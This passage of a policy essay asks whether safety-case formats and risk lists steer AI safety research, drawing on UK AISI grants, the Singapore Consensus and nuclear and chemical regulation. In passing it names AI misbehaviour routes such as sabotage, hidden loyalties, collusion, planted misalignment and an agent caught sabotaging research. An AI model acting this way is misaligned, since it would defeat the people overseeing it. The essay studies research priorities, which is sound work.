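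Casper and Mindermann made societal resilience one of four main areas because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They gave AI agents more space because companies had deployed many more of them. They did not justify either addition by the needs of a safety case, although they regard safety cases as a useful way to combine evidence.

Incidents had an especially strong effect on work against child sexual abuse material, which Anthropic's risk reports don't cover. UK AISI called this work an emerging area in May 2025. By July 2026, it was part of one of the seven policy areas in the Singapore Consensus, which cites an estimate that the number of realistic AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. Casper and Mindermann consider the science comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies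 to adopt common standards. Less research on this harm could therefore be a sign of progress, if companies used the existing methods.

Incidents are a less reliable guide to the test routes. Nobody notices a successful hidden loyalty, and a gradual loss of influence may never produce an event that anyone reports. These routes could stay neglected even if safety cases had no effect on research, because incidents, the other main influence on priorities, wouldn't draw attention to them either.

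Casper and Mindermann know of this kind of neglect and cite *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which Casper co-wrote. They also describe research on AI's wider effects on society as greatly under-emphasised, so the new sections are not proof that much more research was taking place. A topic may join a list of priorities because it is growing or because too few people study it.

The editions are also not independent of the companies and the institute. Tegmark and colleagues drew on research priorities from UK AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and staff from all four contributed to the second edition. A topic that appears in both Anthropic's recommendations and the Consensus may therefore reflect the same judgement repeated. The growth in coverage of gradual loss of influence is more informative, because company risk reports contained no such pathway for Tegmark and colleagues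 to copy.

### Where the grants went

The Alignment Project is the largest of the research funds considered here. In February 2026, UK AISI (2026) announced that the fund was supporting 60 projects. It has £27 million to divide among them, an average of £450,000 each.

UK AISI's fund covers ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and ways to design systems that don't try. Sabotage, spreading misalignment and collusion all fit this description. So does engineered misalignment, since a model with planted aims may attempt something dangerous regardless of who planted them. Research on these four routes could therefore get money even if a company's risk report leaves them out. Gradual loss of human influence fits badly because it can happen without any system attempting anything dangerous, so research on it probably needs another funder.

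The scope shows what applicants could propose and the total shows how much the fund awarded, but neither shows how much went to each route. Someone could estimate the split by sorting the 60 projects by route and counting separately those that help with several. For instance, a project on finding hidden behaviour in models might help with sabotage, rare faults and planted loyalties.

The institute's safety-case sketches help to steer this fund, but some of the specialists it seeks don't yet work on alignment. If a complexity theorist leaves a pure mathematics project to take a grant, the threat routes left out of the sketches don't lose a researcher. They are more likely to lose researchers if the money goes to people who already work on AI safety. The backgrounds of successful applicants would therefore be as useful as their project titles for judging whether the fund draws research away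 from those routes.

UK AISI also runs a smaller Challenge Fund of £5 million, enough for at least 25 projects at the maximum grant of £200,000. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, it covers subjects such as protecting critical systems from failure and preventing misuse. Ministers presented it as a way to build public confidence and so encourage AI use. UK AISI's website separately lists more than £15 million in grants. That figure may include money from the Alignment Project, so adding the three amounts could count some of it twice.

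In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, AISI gives a more general reason for funding research on safeguards: AI's abilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them. This reason would apply with or without a safety case.

*The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out the technical research priorities of Schmidt Sciences, a private funder. The foundation accepts proposals that match none of its questions if they clearly serve the same scientific aims, so researchers can still apply for funding to study threat routes it doesn't list. It took advice from experts in universities, companies and non-profits. Advisers from companies may have brought their employers' priorities with them, so company formats may have influenced the foundation's list.

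### Reasons for the choices, and amounts of research

The reasons that each body gave for its choices vary, sometimes within the same institution.

| Choice | Main reason given | Does the reason involve safety cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's recommended directions | Staff judgements of what matters | No, though the structure is similar |
| UK AISI's control and alignment research | Gaps in arguments for safety | Yes |
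| UK AISI's criminal misuse team | Government focus on security | No |
| UK AISI's work on societal resilience | Wide use of AI with uncertain effects | No |
| UK AISI's team on risks from AI agents | Underdeveloped risk models | No |
| Singapore's new area of societal resilience | More incidents | No |
| Schmidt Sciences' priorities | Expert advice | No |

An institute's stated reasons aren't always its real ones, and it has little reason to announce that it neglected something. Still, safety cases plausibly influence which problems researchers study within alignment and control, while incidents, ministers and the spread of AI seem to decide which broader subjects institutes add. Safety cases would then be most likely to displace other research inside alignment and control, where spreading misalignment competes with sabotage for the same specialists. Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus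 mentions spreading misalignment, which fits that prediction. But few people had written about it by the 2026 meeting, so the omission fits equally well with the view that safety case formats follow research.

None of this establishes how much research each route received. A route's share of funding can also fall without any cut to its existing grants. Suppose that gradual loss of human influence had been getting a fifth of all safety grants, and that none of the Alignment Project's new £27 million went to it. Other funders would have had to give it another £6.75 million to keep its share at a fifth.

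*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical safety staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a threat route's share of those staff would have had to fall by more than half before fewer people worked on it.

Staff numbers are also becoming a poorer measure of research effort. Casper and Mindermann report that AI companies now use their own models to do parts of safety evaluation and oversight, and they want better measures of how research effort divides between people and AI. If a company assigns ten people to a listed route and a large team of AI agents to an unlisted one, a staff count would leave out most of the work on the unlisted route. Automation could reduce displacement by making skilled labour less scarce, but it could also increase it, because agents are easiest to use on problems with clear tests, which tend to be more common in the listed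 routes.

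## What happened to hazards left off official lists in nuclear power and chemical safety

Safety-case formats for AI have existed only since 2024, too short a time to tell whether omitted routes stay neglected. Nuclear power and chemical safety have decades of evidence. The official list for American reactors set out the accidents a plant had to withstand, much as a risk report sets out pathways. The chemical list instead contained substances that regulators knew too little about.

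### Accidents that a reactor had to survive

A design-basis accident is a mishap that engineers must design a plant to withstand. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that early designers couldn't calculate the probability of a reactor accident, so they judged which mishaps were "credible". They counted losing the outside electricity supply as credible, but not a meteor strike. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in 1975, made designers provide safety features for each credible mishap.

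The large break, in which a large cooling pipe ruptures, dominated the list. Water escapes almost at once and the pressure drops, so automatic pumps must flood the core before the fuel melts. In a small break, the water drains more slowly and the pressure stays high. Different pumps are needed, and operators have time to intervene, which can help or make things worse.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that licence applicants had to analyse accidents with a single failure, but not those in which two parts failed independently. The NRC's reviewers also concentrated on equipment labelled "safety-related". At Three Mile Island, a relief valve didn't get this label because a second valve behind it could block the flow, and the second valve didn't get it because the relief valve was in front of it.

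### Research before the accident

Regulators worried about large pipe breaks before they had much research on them. According to *Seventies*, an unsigned history, a government task force concluded in 1967 that a melting core could breach the building around the reactor. Safety then depended on emergency cooling, which engineers had little experience with. In a 1971 experiment in Idaho, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. Public hearings on the problem took up 135 days.

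Much of the research money went to the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho for testing large breaks. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development* says that accident evaluation and the physics of cooling dominated the NRC's research in 1975, and that large breaks were the main subject. The table shows how much money the Idaho laboratory received, not adjusted for inflation.

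| Fiscal year | NRC research budget | Idaho's share | Idaho | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52m | about 40% | $21m | $31m |
| 1981 | $209m | 39% | $82m | $127m |
| 1986 (planned) | $108m | under 18% | under $20m | over $88m |

These figures show that spending was concentrated, but not that it displaced other research. Spending outside Idaho also grew about fourfold between 1975 and 1981, though the totals don't show how much of it went to small breaks. Spending also overstates the imbalance in attention, because a test reactor costs far more than a study of control rooms. LOFT's costs and inflation together made up 70% of the increase that the NRC requested for 1980.

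The best-documented diversion of money took it away from research on the listed hazard. According to *Seventies*, the Atomic Energy Commission took money from LOFT and other safety projects to develop a new type of reactor, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff. Listing the hazard didn't protect the research from an agency that also wanted to promote nuclear power.

Small breaks first got serious attention through a study outside the licensing process. In 1970, Senator Mike Gravel asked to see an unpublished report on the consequences of accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission refused but promised a new study. That study, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, took three years and cost about $4 million. It used fault trees to work out which combinations of failures could melt a core and how likely each was.

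Bartel explains that the study found small breaks more important than people had thought, and large breaks less so. It also identified station blackout, a loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, as a serious danger. The team tried to use realistic rates of human error, but its analysis didn't include the possibility that operators would misread an instrument and switch off pumps they needed. In 1978, an independent review group criticised the study's treatment of human error and warned that the research behind the rules on small breaks and operators' mistakes was inadequate.

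Saul Levine, who had helped run the study and later headed the NRC's research office, tried to follow up its findings. But the review group had also objected to an overconfident executive summary, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of that summary in January 1979. Bartel says most of the studies meant to fill the gaps began only two months later, because of the accident.

### Three Mile Island

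On 28 March 1979, after pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. For more than two hours, the operators didn't realise they were losing coolant. They also turned off emergency cooling that would have kept the accident minor, and part of the core melted.

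The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that regulators and companies had a "preoccupation" with large breaks. They believed that if they could control those, they needn't worry about analysing lesser accidents. That belief was like a residual claim, and it failed because the two kinds of accident need different defences. Automatic equipment handles a large break, but handling a small one may depend on people who understand what is happening. The commission considered the neglect of those people the most serious mistake.

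More research might not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Commission member Pigford points out in *Supplemental View* that engineers had already analysed and predicted accidents of this type. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier warned that operators might wrongly turn off emergency cooling, as they had at another plant, but the operators at Three Mile Island received no new instructions. An NRC inspector who raised the incident at the other plant made no progress for about five months.

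There is also direct evidence that companies used the list as a reason to avoid work. As early as 1975, the NRC considered requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents. The industry's trade association objected, partly because it thought the instruments would cover accidents beyond the design basis. The delay that followed concerned equipment, but a manager could use the same argument against a research project.

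### How research changed, and changed back

Research funding and testing changed quickly after the Three Mile Island accident. By July, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1979) was commenting on a request for extra research funds for the following year. The LOFT test reactor, which had run its first nuclear test of a large pipe break only in December 1978, soon tested small breaks and station blackout too. The NRC later closed LOFT. Between 1981 and 1986, spending on risk assessment doubled while the total research budget fell by about half.

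Research on operators was less secure. The NRC set up a human factors branch in 1981 but cut the work sharply in 1985, citing tight budgets and the completion of several projects (NRC, 1993). Only research on human reliability survived. Its main purpose, according to the National Academies' *Human Performance*, was to supply probabilities of human error for risk assessments. *Human Performance* argues that further work on experts' estimates would yield only more guesses, and calls for research on why people make mistakes.

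When money ran short, the NRC kept the work that fed into a formal safety argument and dropped work that might have explained the errors. This is the strongest evidence in the nuclear record that credit matters. However, some of the other projects had finished, so the NRC may not have cut all of them to save the one it kept.

The NRC restored the wider programme in 1987, after the National Academies recommended it and human error kept appearing in incident reports. By 1993, requests from the agency's own offices determined all its human factors research. A project on how management affects safety had stalled because researchers couldn't find an affordable way to express an organisation's quality as a number for a risk assessment.

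Correction took about four years for small breaks, from the 1975 study to the research that followed the accident, and 13 years for station blackout, until the NRC issued a rule in 1988. Research on operators recovered, lapsed and recovered again. In the National Academies' *Introduction*, the same panel complained in 1988 that the industry was still applying technical solutions to human problems.

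The nuclear evidence supports the claim that an official list can steer research and then become hard to change. Regulators needed evidence about large breaks before most of the research was done, and priorities didn't change promptly after the 1975 findings. The evidence doesn't show that researchers left small breaks to work on large ones. Difficulty also explains some of the early neglect. In 1953, a statistician at General Electric proposed studying how chains of small malfunctions could end in disaster, but within eight months the company found it couldn't produce realistic probabilities. Difficulty became a much weaker explanation after the 1975 study showed what fault trees could do.

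### Chemicals that researchers already knew

Chemical research can be used to test what happens when a regulator publicly names neglected hazards. *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication* (Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues, 2011) used registry numbers to identify the chemicals in 119,636 articles published in 78 journals between 2000 and 2009. Counting each article once for every chemical it covered gave 760,056 links between articles and chemicals.

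The 20 most-studied environmental chemicals accounted for 12% of the links. Copper had the most, with 9,573, followed by lead with 8,926, and the ranking hardly changed over the decade. The 13 widely produced chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had marked in 2006 as high priorities for study had 352 links in total. One of them had 242, and five had none.

The EPA's list had little visible effect. The 13 chemicals averaged 36 links a year from 2000 to 2006 and 39 a year from 2007 to 2009. (These averages imply a total of 369, slightly more than the 352 reported.) If the counts vary at random, the data rule out a rise of more than about a third. In 2010 the chemicals had 34 links. Triclocarban, an exception to the pattern, seems to have had 22 of them. The other 12 chemicals together had about 12, down from about 35 a year.

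Three or four years may be too short a test, since researchers need time to get grants, do the work and publish it. Companies may also have produced safety data that never reached a journal, and the search by registry number may have missed some articles. But the wider gap in testing had lasted much longer. A study in the early 1980s found that 78% of the most commonly produced industrial chemicals hadn't had even minimal toxicity testing. Follow-up studies more than a decade later found little improvement, and a voluntary programme with industry received late, incomplete and poor-quality submissions. The problem remained in 2011.

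Grandjean and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "Matthew effect", in which chemicals attract more research because they are already well studied. Laboratories have cheap instruments for measuring metals, supervisors recommend methods they know, and funders can easily find experts to judge the proposals. The study's data show more clearly that the same chemicals remained well studied than that their advantage grew. Links to the top 20 chemicals rose by 70% over the decade while all links doubled, so the top 20's share fell by about 15%.

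Some of the continued focus on familiar pollutants may also be justified, because people are still exposed to lead and many others. The study didn't assess whether each article was worth writing. Even so, it supports the view that habit and convenience can keep a hazard neglected even when no safety-case format leaves it out. It also suggests that naming a hazard isn't enough to attract research, at least within a few years and without funding or a duty to study it.

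### Limits of the comparison with AI

An American utility needed a licence to run a reactor, and to get one it had to analyse the design-basis accidents. The EPA's list put no comparable pressure on the university researchers who wrote many of the articles. A list of AI threat routes should affect research less than the nuclear list did, because companies can usually release a model without a regulator accepting their safety case. It probably has more effect than the EPA's list, since managers at AI companies care about their lists even when the law doesn't require them.

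Nuclear technology also changed slowly. Engineers conceived LOFT in 1963 and ran its first nuclear test 15 years later. An AI research team can build a new evaluation in months, and Anthropic revises its risk report several times a year. AI developers could therefore correct an omission much faster, but they also have less time to do it. Reactors stayed largely unchanged during a four-year delay, which would span many generations of AI models.

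Nuclear safety research was also funded differently from AI safety research. The NRC decided what applicants had to analyse and paid for much of the country's nuclear safety research, while reactor makers and utilities paid for most of the rest. In 1986 the NRC planned to send about 86% of its contract money to government bodies, mostly national laboratories, and 2.9% to universities. Charities and government institutes that don't license models fund some AI safety research, so work on an omitted route is more likely to be funded from outside the system that produced the list.

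Three Mile Island was a sudden, public accident that investigators could trace to particular failures. An AI agent caught sabotaging research might prompt a similar response. Gradual loss of human influence, however, is more like slow chemical pollution.
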